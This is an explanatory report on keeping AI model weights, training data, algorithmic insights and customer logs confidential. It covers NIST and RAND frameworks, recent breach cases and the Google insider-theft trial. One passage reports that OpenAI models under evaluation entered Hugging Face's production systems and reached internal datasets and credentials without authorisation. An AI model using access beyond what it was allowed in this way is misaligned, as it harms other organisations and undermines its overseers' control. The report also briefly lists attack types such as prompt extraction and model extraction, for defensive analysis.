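# Confidentiality of Model Weights, Training Data and Other Proprietary Information in AI Systems

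## What does confidentiality mean, and what do AI developers keep confidential?

Confidentiality is one of the basic aims of information security. It means ensuring that only authorized people see information or pass it on. For a company that builds AI systems, that information includes the trained models, the data and methods used to build them, and whatever customers type into them. Some of it is worth a lot of money, some is personal, and nearly all of it is easy to copy once someone has access.

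The usual American definition of confidentiality comes from the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for federal information security, which describe it as "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure", including protecting personal privacy and proprietary information. A patient's question to a medical chatbot falls under personal privacy. Proprietary information is what a company owns and withholds for commercial reasons, such as the file that holds a trained model. Trade-secret law protects much of the same material but applies its own tests. Congress passed the present text of the definition in 2014, but the wording already appears in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199), published in 2004 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes security standards for the federal government.

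The same passage of the statute sets two other aims, integrity and availability. Integrity means guarding information against improper change or destruction. Availability means that people who need the information can get it reliably and on time. Security specialists call confidentiality, integrity and availability the CIA triad, after their initials.

### Weights, inference and the triad

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, calculates a probability for every possible next token in a text. Tokens are words or pieces of words, each represented by a number. The program combines these numbers with an enormous set of stored numbers, called weights or parameters. The weights start out close to random and are set automatically by training, which repeatedly gives the model a stretch of text, measures how wrong its predictions were, and shifts each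 weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough text, the predictions become good. The code that runs the calculation is short compared with the weights, and much of it follows published designs, so a leading model differs from a useless one of the same structure almost entirely in the values of its weights.

Most customers never hold a model's weights. They send text to the developer's servers through an API, an interface for requests from other software. The servers run the trained model to produce an answer, a process called inference, and send the answer back. The developer can therefore charge for each request, refuse some requests and cut off a customer. Someone with the weights, the code and enough suitable chips can run the model without the developer's consent or knowledge.

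The size of the file follows from a simple product:

file size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with one trillion parameters takes up one terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte, or two terabytes at two bytes each, a common format. Engineers can also compress the weights to half a byte each, with some loss of accuracy, which reduces the model to 500 gigabytes. Developers of closed models seldom publish parameter counts, but VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* described the weights of an early version of Anthropic's Claude as a "terabyte-sized" file, which would fit on a pocket-sized portable drive.

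Each of the three aims can fail without the others. If an intruder copies the weights file, confidentiality has failed, but the developer still has its own copy and the service runs as before, so the loss may go unnoticed for a long time. If the intruder instead changes some of the weights so that the model writes code with a security hole whenever a request contains a certain phrase, integrity has failed. If somebody floods the servers with traffic until customers can get no answers, availability has failed, even though the weights are still secret and intact.

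### What "authorised" does in the definition

The statutory definition requires that authorised restrictions on information hold, not that the information be secret. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model) has authorised everyone to have them, so no download is a breach. If an employee posts the same file a week before the planned release, that is a breach. In FIPS 199, NIST likewise defines a loss of confidentiality as the *unauthorised* disclosure of information. Whether developers should publish their weights is a separate dispute.

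Authorisation can also cover some actions and not others. The statute lists access and disclosure separately, and an engineer may well have permission to load the weights onto a server but not to take them home. A cloud company's contract may allow it to store a file but not to open it. A customer may read the model's answers but may have agreed not to train a competing model on them.

Breaches of confidentiality are hardest to identify when every disclosure was authorised. Suppose a customer sends a million permitted requests and works out from the answers something the developer meant to keep confidential, such as a passage of training text or part of the weights. The statutory wording does not settle whether a restriction has failed in this case, and much depends on what the developer's terms forbid. Security researchers still treat it as an attack and have a classification for it.

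### The assets, in the order a developer makes them

Owners cannot really undo the disclosure of a digital file, because they cannot be sure that every copy is gone. They can sometimes make the leaked copy worthless, as a bank does when it replaces a stolen card number, but AI developers can do this for very few of their secrets.

Most **training data**, by volume, is text from public websites. The pages are not secret, but the developer's way of selecting and cleaning them may be. The confidential parts are material licensed from publishers, data that business customers supply so that a model can learn their work, and examples that contractors write or grade by hand. Publishers, customers and contracting firms therefore hold copies too. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), cites an older estimate that a model of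 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training text. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 44 terabytes, compared with about one terabyte for the model's weights at two bytes each. The contractor-made datasets are tiny by comparison but cost far more per word. A leak of any training data cannot be undone, and if the data describe people, those people bear the harm.

**Code and algorithmic insights** are the developer's know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines such insights as the new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They include ways of training a model, improving it after the main training run, and running it more cheaply. Some can be explained in a few sentences, while others need tens of thousands of lines of code,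 which is still only a few megabytes. They are recorded in code repositories, internal documents, slides and chat messages, and researchers who know them take that knowledge along when they change jobs. An owner cannot take back an idea once it has leaked, but the study gives each insight a "shelf life" of weeks to years before something better replaces it or someone else finds it independently. During that time, a stolen method can be more valuable than a stolen model, because a rival with enough chips and engineers can apply it to every model it trains afterwards.

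**Checkpoints** are copies of the weights that the training software saves at intervals so that a crash does not wipe out weeks of work. There may be a great many of them, stored on the training cluster, which may belong to a cloud provider. Each is at least as large as the final file, and often several times larger, because the software also saves the extra values it needs to resume training. A late checkpoint is nearly as good as the finished model, and one from before safety training has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests, so a developer that guards only the final version leaves most of the value unprotected.

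**The final weights** get most of the attention. RAND's earlier report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), called them the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation, because a thief who obtains them can immediately use the product of the organisation's spending on data, algorithms and computing. The report considers five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, use inside the company, service to the public through an API, and installation on a customer's own premises, which puts another copy on the customer's machines. The developer cannot switch off a stolen copy or correct its faults, and the copy loses value only as better models appear. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that it may also reveal some of the methods used to make it.

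**System prompts** are instructions that a developer, or a business building on its model, places ahead of the user's message, such as what role to play, what tone to take and what to avoid. A prompt may run from one line to many pages, which is kilobytes at most. If a prompt leaks, its owner can write a new one in an afternoon, but a competitor may already have learned from the old one how the product works, or an attacker where its defences are.

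**Reasoning traces** are the intermediate text that many models write before the final answer. The servers that run the model generate one for each request, and it may be much longer than the answer. Providers often show customers only a summary, partly because the full text is good training material for a rival. A single leaked trace hardly matters, but a rival that has trained on a large collection keeps the benefit whatever the provider does next.

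**Customer logs** contain customers' questions, the documents they upload and the answers they receive. The developer may keep these logs, and so may its cloud host and the business whose product the customer was using. A million conversations of a thousand words each take up only about six gigabytes, less than a hundredth of the size of a one-terabyte weight file. If a diagnosis or legal question leaks, it can't be made private again.

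Among these assets, size is a poor guide to value, but the weights' size makes them easier to protect. A terabyte of weights is slow to move, and a developer can confine it to a few guarded servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that developers cannot protect insights in a comparable way, because people must discuss them and write them down to use them.

### Rating a weight file under FIPS 199

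FIPS 199 gives an organisation a way to record how much each aim matters for a given type of information. It binds only US federal agencies, though NIST invites private operators of critical infrastructure to consider it. The organisation picks a level for each aim according to the harm a failure could do: LOW for a limited adverse effect, MODERATE for a serious one, and HIGH for a severe or catastrophic one. Major financial loss, loss of life and the inability to carry out a primary function all count as HIGH. The organisation has to judge the likelihood of a failure separately, using what it knows about its attackers and its own weak points.

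For the unreleased weights of a leading model, a developer might reasonably arrive at this:

SC model weights = {(confidentiality, HIGH), (integrity, HIGH), (availability, MODERATE)}

"SC" stands for security category. Confidentiality is HIGH because a competitor with the file could sell the same service without paying for the training, and a thief could retrain the model to drop its refusals and then put it to dangerous use. Integrity is HIGH because every customer's answers come from the same weights, so one alteration affects them all. Availability is more arguable. Serving customers is a primary function, and the company cannot do it without the file, but the rating also depends on how long a disruption lasts. A developer with good backups can reload the weights within hours, while one that kept a single copy would have to rate availability HIGH.

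When a developer publishes a model's weights, their confidentiality rating should change to "not applicable", which NIST uses for public information and permits only for confidentiality. The integrity rating stays the same, since people who download the file still need to know that nobody has tampered with it. The availability rating could drop to LOW once many sites hold copies.

Under the scheme, a computer system's rating for each aim is the highest rating of any information stored on it, which NIST calls the high water mark. An internal wiki therefore rates HIGH for confidentiality if even one page describes a training method that rates HIGH, however routine the other pages are. Password files and encryption keys likewise need the same protection as the most sensitive information they unlock. This is manageable for weights, which can stay on a few machines, but for insights it could mean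 rating much of an AI company's everyday software HIGH.

### How NIST classifies attacks that extract data or models

FIPS 199 rates the damage but does not cover how an attack is carried out. The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classifies methods of attack specific to machine learning by the attacker's goal. Three of the goals follow the triad: availability breakdown, integrity violation and "privacy compromise". For generative AI (models that produce text, images and similar content), the taxonomy adds a fourth, misuse enablement, in which the attacker bypasses the developer's restrictions on what the model will produce.

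The word "privacy" can mislead here. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that traditional security would speak of confidentiality, and explain that researchers on attacks against machine learning have tended to use "privacy" for secrets about the model as well as for information about people. A rival that works out a model's architecture has thus committed a privacy compromise, even if no individual's privacy is at stake. Within the category the authors separate attacks on data from attacks on the model, and give each attack a number. The main ones are these:

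| Number | Attack | What the attacker obtains |
|---|---|---|
| .031 | Model extraction | Weights or architecture |
| .032 | Reconstruction | The content of individual training records |
| .033 | Membership inference | Whether a particular record was in the training data |
| .034 | Property inference | Facts about the training data as a whole, such as the share of records with a sensitive trait |
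| .035 | Prompt extraction | The system prompt |
| .036 | Leaking information from user interactions | What a user has told the system |
| .038 | Data extraction | Training text, or private documents supplied to the model while it runs |
| .039 | Compromising connected resources | Material in other systems that the model can reach |

The index lists model extraction only under predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast), but the text and the attack diagram also place it under generative AI.

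Many of these attacks require only the ability to send requests and read the answers, so even if a developer uses cryptographic methods to keep the data hidden throughout training, the finished model may still reveal some of it to a skilled questioner. Vassilev and colleagues also observe that model extraction is often a step towards other attacks. An attacker who knows the weights can design much stronger attacks on the model's behaviour, so a loss of confidentiality can lead to a loss of integrity.

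The table does not cover intruders who log into a server and copies of the weight file they take. It leaves such break-ins to older cybersecurity taxonomies, so it includes only one of the two routes by which the same data can leave a company. NIST is working on break-ins separately. Its project on Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (formerly Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) adapts the agency's general list of security controls to AI, and NIST names training data and model weights among the components it will cover. The plan that NIST (2026) circulated in January includes a volume of controls specifically for AI developers.

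## How have weights and training data leaked so far?

The best-known leaks of complete model weights, from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024, began with copies that the developers had shared. The cases reported in 2026 mostly involved data and passwords. Several began at suppliers that run models, store files or prepare training data for others.

### Weights that recipients passed on

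Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. It sent the weights only to researchers who applied and accepted a noncommercial licence. About a week later somebody shared the files as a torrent, and a link appeared on the message board 4chan. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of it on to others, so there was no central copy to delete. The largest model, with 65 billion parameters, took up 130 gigabytes. All four took up about 236 gigabytes, which a good home connection could download overnight. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted or linked to the files, but copies kept circulating. By the middle of March hobbyists were running a compressed version of the smallest model on laptops. In July Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download.

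In late January 2024 an anonymous account uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that Mistral offered only through its API. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He said it was a compressed, watermarked version of an old model retrained from Llama 2. A watermark is a hidden pattern that can help an owner recognise its own model. Mensch didn't demand the file's removal, but suggested that the uploader credit Mistral.

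Meta and Mistral learned of these leaks quickly because the leakers wanted everyone to have the files. If a recipient had quietly sold a copy to one buyer, the developer might never have found out.

### Mercor and Hugging Face

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write and grade training examples for AI developers. In March 2026 attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software package that many companies use to send requests to different models. Mercor confirmed at the end of the month that it was one of thousands of companies affected. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code, a database and recordings of interviews with contractors. Mercor did not confirm this claim at the time.

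For AI developers, the more serious question was whether the thieves had obtained data from their training projects. The instructions a developer gives to contractors, and the scales they use to grade answers, can show a competitor what the developer is trying to improve and how. Meta paused its work with Mercor, and OpenAI said it was investigating whether its own training data had been exposed. The evidence that any particular developer lost data is much weaker than the evidence for the break-in itself.

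Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had entered part of the company's production infrastructure. The agents turned out to be OpenAI models that OpenAI had been evaluating. They reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that let a person or program into a system) that Hugging Face's services used. The company was still checking whether any partner or customer data was affected. It had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, which matters because many people download them and run them on their own machines.

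OpenAI (2026) had its Safety and Security Committee oversee its review and promised a technical report. By 29 July it had brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done in its own and Hugging Face's networks, and how other companies were affected. It was also working with METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour. The access to the datasets was a breach of confidentiality because Hugging Face had not authorised it, even if nobody meant to sell or use them.

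### The two entries at Fireworks AI

The best-documented case involving a supplier is that of Fireworks AI, which runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers and offers tools for training them further. Customers may store datasets, checkpoints and conversations with such a company, along with keys to their own systems.

On 6 October 2026, Fireworks found that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares the notices that Fireworks and its customers published. It reports that the intruder used the credentials to read environment variables (settings that a program reads when it starts) in a limited number of customers' evaluation jobs, which are test runs of a model. These variables included API keys and tokens that customers had stored there. Fireworks wrote in its first bulletin that it had no evidence of access to customers' models,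 datasets, training data or inference traffic.

The second intruder got in through a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The cloud company had a security incident on 23 October, and the next day the intruder used its access to run an unauthorised workload on those machines, which exposed more customer data. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of Fireworks' later bulletin, reports that Fireworks noticed the intrusion the same day and saw no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems after 25 October.

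On 9 November Fireworks published a much wider account. It had hired Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and reported that intruders had reached customers' account and billing information. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that this included invoices and payment history but not card numbers, which Fireworks does not store. For a limited set of accounts, the intruders had also reached "secrets [credentials], datasets and incomplete models".

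Press reports disagree about which intrusion led to that last loss. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal, links it to the misuse of credentials in early October. Cornelißen's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) links it to the intrusion on 24 October. Bloomberg also cites an unnamed person who said the second breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

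This account came 34 days after the first discovery. Fireworks' first bulletin may well have been accurate when the company wrote it, since "no evidence of access" early in an investigation can mean that nobody has finished reading the logs. But the phrase doesn't rule out access, so a customer deciding whether to replace its keys is safer assuming that an intruder took everything the stolen credentials could open until the investigation shows otherwise.

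The published descriptions don't make clear what "incomplete models" means. The intruders may have copied part of a weight file, which they probably cannot run, or a whole checkpoint from an unfinished training run, which is a working model. Since Fireworks specialises in open-weight models, the stolen files may also have been customers' adaptations of models that anyone can download. In that case, the customers lost their adaptations and whatever the weights retain of their data, which is a real loss but much smaller than losing the unreleased weights of a leading model.

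Fireworks revoked and replaced the affected credentials, removed unnecessary access rights and tightened its network. It also stopped letting customers transfer datasets themselves for some jobs, and moved some training to an isolated environment. By mid-November it had not explained how its internal credentials were first compromised.

### What Uber, Cursor and Notion reported

Hackers broke into a cloud storage account that **Uber** had set up so that a provider could do work for it. Uber's notices did not name the provider, but TechCrunch identified it as Fireworks in a report quoted in Slashdot's *Uber Says Hackers Stole Info On Nearly 150K Driver's Licenses* (2026). The hackers opened images of driving licences and extracted names, home addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers, according to CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026). Uber notified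 149,346 people.

According to David's timeline, which draws on Uber's notice to the Iowa attorney general, the intruders accessed this data on 7 October, a day after Fireworks had found the misuse and begun to contain it. The provider told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the connection. Uber's investigators confirmed the access on 13 October, as Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers’ License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026), and Uber said it had found no misuse of the data so far. Uber had alerts for unauthorised access, but they did not go off because the intruders logged in with the provider's valid credentials. Such alerts can catch intruders with valid credentials only if they also check something else, such as where a request comes from or how much data it covers.

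**Cursor**, which makes a programming tool with built-in AI agents, lost data that it was allowed to use for training. It had been sharing agent traces with Fireworks. These are records of sessions in which an agent worked on a user's code. Most dated from 2025, and all came from users who had not turned on the product's Privacy Mode. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, dated 13 November, describes how the intruder went on from there:

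1. The intruder obtained a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and copied traces from the storage area the two companies shared. The key allowed only reading.
2. A few traces contained credentials that nobody had removed. With these, the intruder got into some of the online tools that Cursor's staff used.
3. Through those tools the intruder reached archived source code, support emails, summaries of some agent conversations, and credentials that users had sent to the support team.
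4. On 29 October the intruder used a stolen credential to place malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the server that delivers extensions to Cursor's users.

The copies stayed up for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received one. Anthropic's own systems and the original source of the extension were not involved. Cursor said that fewer than 0.05% of users had traces exposed and less than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed. Although these shares are small, a handful of credentials in old training data was enough to turn a loss of confidentiality into a loss of integrity. Making the key read-only stopped the intruder from changing the traces but did not protect the passwords inside them.

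Cursor moved all its inference away from Fireworks, cut off Fireworks' access to shared datasets and replaced all the credentials in its internal systems. Where possible, it also limited service providers' credentials to certain networks, so that a stolen key would not work elsewhere. Cursor last saw activity from the attacker on 1 November and blocked it.

**Notion**, which makes software for shared notes and documents, used Fireworks to run open-weight models and to sort customers' AI chats by type for a feature called Insights. On the evening of 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted its data at Fireworks on 4 November. Two days later, Fireworks warned that customer data might also be involved. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports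 that the stolen data included chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of workspaces. For the vast majority of the affected workspaces, nothing attached to the chats showed who had written them. The text of a chat can still identify its author. Notion advised customers to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into chats.

Cornelißen, citing Notion's help page, reports that Fireworks had promised Notion by contract to keep no data, but Notion learned during the investigation that Fireworks had kept some. Fireworks said in its November bulletin that its inference service keeps nothing by default and that it had no evidence of leaked prompts or outputs. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the transcripts came from stored datasets or from a service that the default did not cover. In either case, Notion could not check from outside what Fireworks kept. Deleting the data on 4 November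 protected it against further theft but could not affect copies the intruders already had.

David points out that the public statements do not confirm that a single intrusion lay behind the losses at all three companies.

### LLMjacking

Fireworks linked the attack to a financially motivated group that sells stolen access to language models. Security companies call this LLMjacking. The thief steals an API key or a cloud login, then uses it to send requests to a model or resells the access at a discount, and the victim gets the bill. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, describes an underground market for such credentials. According to Greig's report on it, the researchers saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and some organisations lost a total of $1 million before they shut the thieves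 out. Some groups now specialise in breaking in and leave the resale to others.

An LLMjacker steals access to a model but never obtains its weights. The model still runs on the provider's servers, so the provider's safety filters and record-keeping still apply, and the access ends when someone revokes the key. Someone who steals the weights escapes these controls but has to pay for the computing, which an LLMjacker charges to the victim.

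The same break-in can give attackers both model access and stored data, because a credential used for inference may also open storage. If Fireworks is right about the motive, attackers looking for model access to resell also took datasets and parts of models. Other companies had similar incidents that month. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, counted at least nine platforms that disclosed incidents in October, and had added three more by 3 November. They describe a series of attacks with AI agents that led to large-scale LLMjacking. One of the three platforms added later, Nvidia's Brev, had an incident that lasted from 4 to 20 October.

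### The cases compared

| Case | Route | Material taken | Time to detection | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Copy meant for approved researchers | Complete weights | Leak public about a week after release | Takedown requests, with little effect |
| Mistral, 2024 | Employee of an early-access customer | Complete weights of an older model, compressed | Confirmed within days of the upload | Request for credit |
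| Mercor, March 2026 | Malicious code in a software package | Source code, database and interviews, by the thieves' account | Confirmed publicly about a week after the attack on the package | Investigation; Meta paused work |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's models under evaluation | Internal datasets, several credentials | Found in the week of 13 July | Reviews by both companies and outside advisers |
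| Fireworks, first entry | Misused internal credentials | Customers' keys and billing data; datasets and incomplete models, by Bloomberg's account | Found 6 October; start not public | New credentials, tighter access |
| Fireworks, second entry | Cloud company hosting development machines | More customer data | Same day | Isolated systems, limits on dataset transfers |
| Uber | Fireworks' credentials | Licence details of 149,346 people | Access on 7 October; Uber told on 9 October | Connection cut, credit monitoring offered |
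| Cursor | Key issued to Fireworks | Agent traces, archived code, support data | Date not public; malicious extension up for about 11 hours | Credentials replaced, Fireworks cut off |
| Notion | Data held by Fireworks | Chat transcripts | Told on 2 November; customer data raised on 6 November | Disconnection, deletion |

A case appears in this table only if somebody noticed the theft and somebody made it public. The LLaMA and Mistral leakers posted the files publicly. Criminals who want a ransom announce what they have, and those who resell model access run up bills that the victim eventually sees. American states also require companies to notify people whose licence details have leaked, so Uber had to file notices. A foreign intelligence service that copied a weight file would have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer might not notice. Discovery can be slow even when the thief is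 an employee. Google learned only in late 2023 that its engineer Linwei Ding had been copying AI trade secrets since 2022. The table also leaves out companies that train their models on the answers of a rival's model, because they don't need to take any files.

The public cases therefore give a minimum number of thefts, and probably overstate the share committed by criminals after quick money. Readers also can't use them to rank companies, because a company that monitors its systems well and reports what it finds will appear to have more breaches than one that does neither. The table includes no theft of a leading closed model's weights, but this is weak evidence that none has happened.

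## How do insiders take secrets, and what limits them?

Insiders can be employees, contractors or a supplier's staff. They already have permission to open what they steal, so passwords and firewalls do little to stop them. The most detailed public record of an insider taking an AI developer's secrets comes from *United States v. Linwei Ding*, the prosecution of a Google engineer whose copying went unnoticed for about 19 months.

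### What Ding took from Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to develop software for the data centres where it trains and runs AI models. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023.

Prosecutors sorted the trade secrets in these files into seven categories. Three covered the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an AI chip that Google designs: the chip's internal specifications, the machines built around it and the software that manages them. Two covered the machines and software for graphics processing units (GPUs), which Google buys from another company. The last two covered the SmartNIC, a network card that moves data quickly between machines, and its software. A jury later convicted Ding on all seven categories, which proves the theft but not every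 detail in the indictment.

Ding took know-how for building and running an AI supercomputer. None of the categories included model weights. The Wire China reported that he took more than 14,000 pages in all, of which prosecutors said 2,425 contained trade secrets. Even at a megabyte a page, 14,000 pages would come to 14 gigabytes, about a seventieth of a one-terabyte weight file.

The copying began in the same month that Ding had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up. In June 2022 Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software to make thousands of AI chips work together. He did not tell Google about the offer or the company.

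### How the files left and how Google found out

Prosecutors described Google's safeguards at length, partly because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it. Google had guards, cameras and badge readers, required staff to log in with two-factor authentication, and let only recognised devices join its network. A data loss prevention system, which monitors a network for confidential material leaving it, logged certain transfers. Another system compared badge scans with the location of logins and raised an alarm if an employee seemed to be in two places at once.

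Ding got past the transfer monitoring with ordinary office software. He copied text and screenshots from internal documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them, including 129 on the first day. According to The Wire China, Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that this removed the folder names and authors' identifiers that the monitoring software relied on.

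The volume of traffic also made Ding's copying harder to detect. Google's software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day. At that rate, it would have logged about two billion over the period of his copying, and his thousand or so files made up about one in two million of those events. A detector that wrongly flagged only one harmless event in 100,000 would still produce about 60 false alarms a day.

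Google first noticed a problem in December 2023, when Ding uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account while he was in China. Some contained information about colleagues, and investigators wondered whether he planned to leave and recruit them. On 8 December he told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He declared in a signed affidavit that he had deleted everything confidential, and the investigator closed the case. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which would be after he signed the affidavit.

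He resigned on 26 December. Two days later he tried to open a large number of internal documents, and that night somebody outside Google told the company about a presentation he had given in Beijing in November. He had presented as Zhisuan's chief executive and shown a slide offering to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Google suspended his network access about an hour after the tip. It searched his past activity only after that, and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

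Footage of the building's entrance also showed investigators that another employee had scanned Ding's badge on three days when he was in China. She was his intern, and she testified that he hadn't told her he was there to raise money. His laptop's address should have shown that he was abroad. The indictment describes an alarm for this situation, but Google did not flag the mismatch between the address and the badge scans. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

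### The verdict, the acquittal and the sentence

At the trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyers accepted that he had copied the documents but denied that the 105 at issue were trade secrets. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), they told the jury that Google had already published much of the technology in patents and had labelled even a cartoon "Confidential". They compared the documents to single puzzle pieces, worth little without the billions of dollars Google had spent on its data centres.

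In closing arguments, the defense said that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the indictment, in which prosecutors alleged that Google restricted all seven categories of trade secrets to staff whose work required them.

The two sides' experts also disagreed about how useful the documents would be to a competitor. The government's witnesses testified that the papers would let a rival skip much of the work of designing an AI supercomputer. A defence witness thought it very implausible that anybody could rebuild Google's system from them. Both could be right, since a document can save a competitor months of work without being a complete set of plans. The defence also stressed that prosecutors had no evidence that Ding sent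 the secrets to anyone.

On 29 January, after deliberating for less than three hours, the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. He faced one count of theft of trade secrets and one of economic espionage for each category. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for one. Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled earlier that the foreign government need not have sponsored the theft, Courthouse News reported.

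On 20 August Chhabria upheld the theft convictions but acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his reasons. None of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to have ties to the government, and nothing indicated that he meant to give it the secrets. At most, the evidence from September to December 2023 suggested that he had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The espionage counts covered earlier uploads, made between June 2022 and April 2023, so that later intent could not support them.

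Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one year in prison less a day. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, also reported two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, though Business Today (2026) gave the fine as $25,000. The maximum was ten years in prison for each theft count. In another case, an engineer who pleaded guilty to taking files on missile-detection technology received 46 months, according to the US Department of Justice. Ding's sentence might not do much to deter an employee considering a similar theft.

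On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus, which had invested in Zhisuan, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry called the move "egregious" and promised unspecified countermeasures, according to *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, a 2026 Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The Justice Department is appealing against Ding's espionage acquittal. Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

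### Why know-how is harder to contain than a weight file

Weights can stay on a few guarded servers, but Ding needed design documents on his laptop to do his job. In their July 2026 RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, changed the whole field, yet someone could have explained the idea in a conversation.

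The study lists 44 ways for an attacker to obtain such insights. Most also apply to weights, but six are new, because a person can see, overhear or remember an insight:

| Category | Number of methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Attacking software that nobody has updated |
| Compromising credentials | 3 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining access controls | 2 | Breaking the login system |
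| Bypassing access controls | 2 | Finding a less secure copy |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Getting a coding assistant to reveal restricted code |
| Human intelligence | 7 | Bribing an employee, or drawing one out in conversation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 9 | Filming a whiteboard through a window |
| Physical access | 9 | Reading a screen over someone's shoulder |
| Supply chain | 4 | Planting code in a package that the developer uses |

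The experts consulted for the study worried most about human intelligence, the methods that work through people. They also judged that amateurs could carry out several methods, including using exposed passwords or former employees, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

The paper sets out five insight security levels (ISLs) to match defences to attackers. Each level includes the measures of those below it and builds on RAND's separate levels for model weights.

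| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Software that looks for intruders on important computers |
| ISL2 | One skilled hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Access by job role, encrypted disks, exit procedures |
| ISL3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, data loss prevention, limits on copying and screenshots, screening of new hires |
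| ISL4 | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's help | Two-person access, no outside devices in secure areas, strict travel rules |
| ISL5 | 1,000 specialists with several years, up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure | Security-cleared staff, no remote work, isolated buildings, living quarters on site |

The claim for ISL5 is weaker than the table's heading suggests, since it is only that one could plausibly claim ISL5 would stop most such operations. The levels rest on the judgement of 20 experts, and nobody has tested them against real attackers. Only one of the 20 had expertise in AI research, so the panel was better placed to judge the threats than to judge how the defences would affect a research team.

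### What each control would have done at Google

**Least privilege** means giving people only the access their work requires. If the defence was right that 160,000 employees could open many of the documents, Google was not applying least privilege to those documents. But Ding worked on both GPUs and TPUs, so even a strict policy would have let him read much of what he took. It might have kept him from the chip's internal specifications, since engineers can often write software to manage thousands of chips without them.

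**Compartments** take this further by dividing secrets into groups, each with its own list of approved people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat them as the main defence for know-how. At ISL2, the company shares sensitive work only with the teams that need it. At ISL3, it formally names its compartments and enforces them with software, and at ISL4 it separates them with encryption. Compartments might have confined Ding to one or two of the seven categories, but his job was to make chips, machines and software work together, which requires knowing about several parts of the system.

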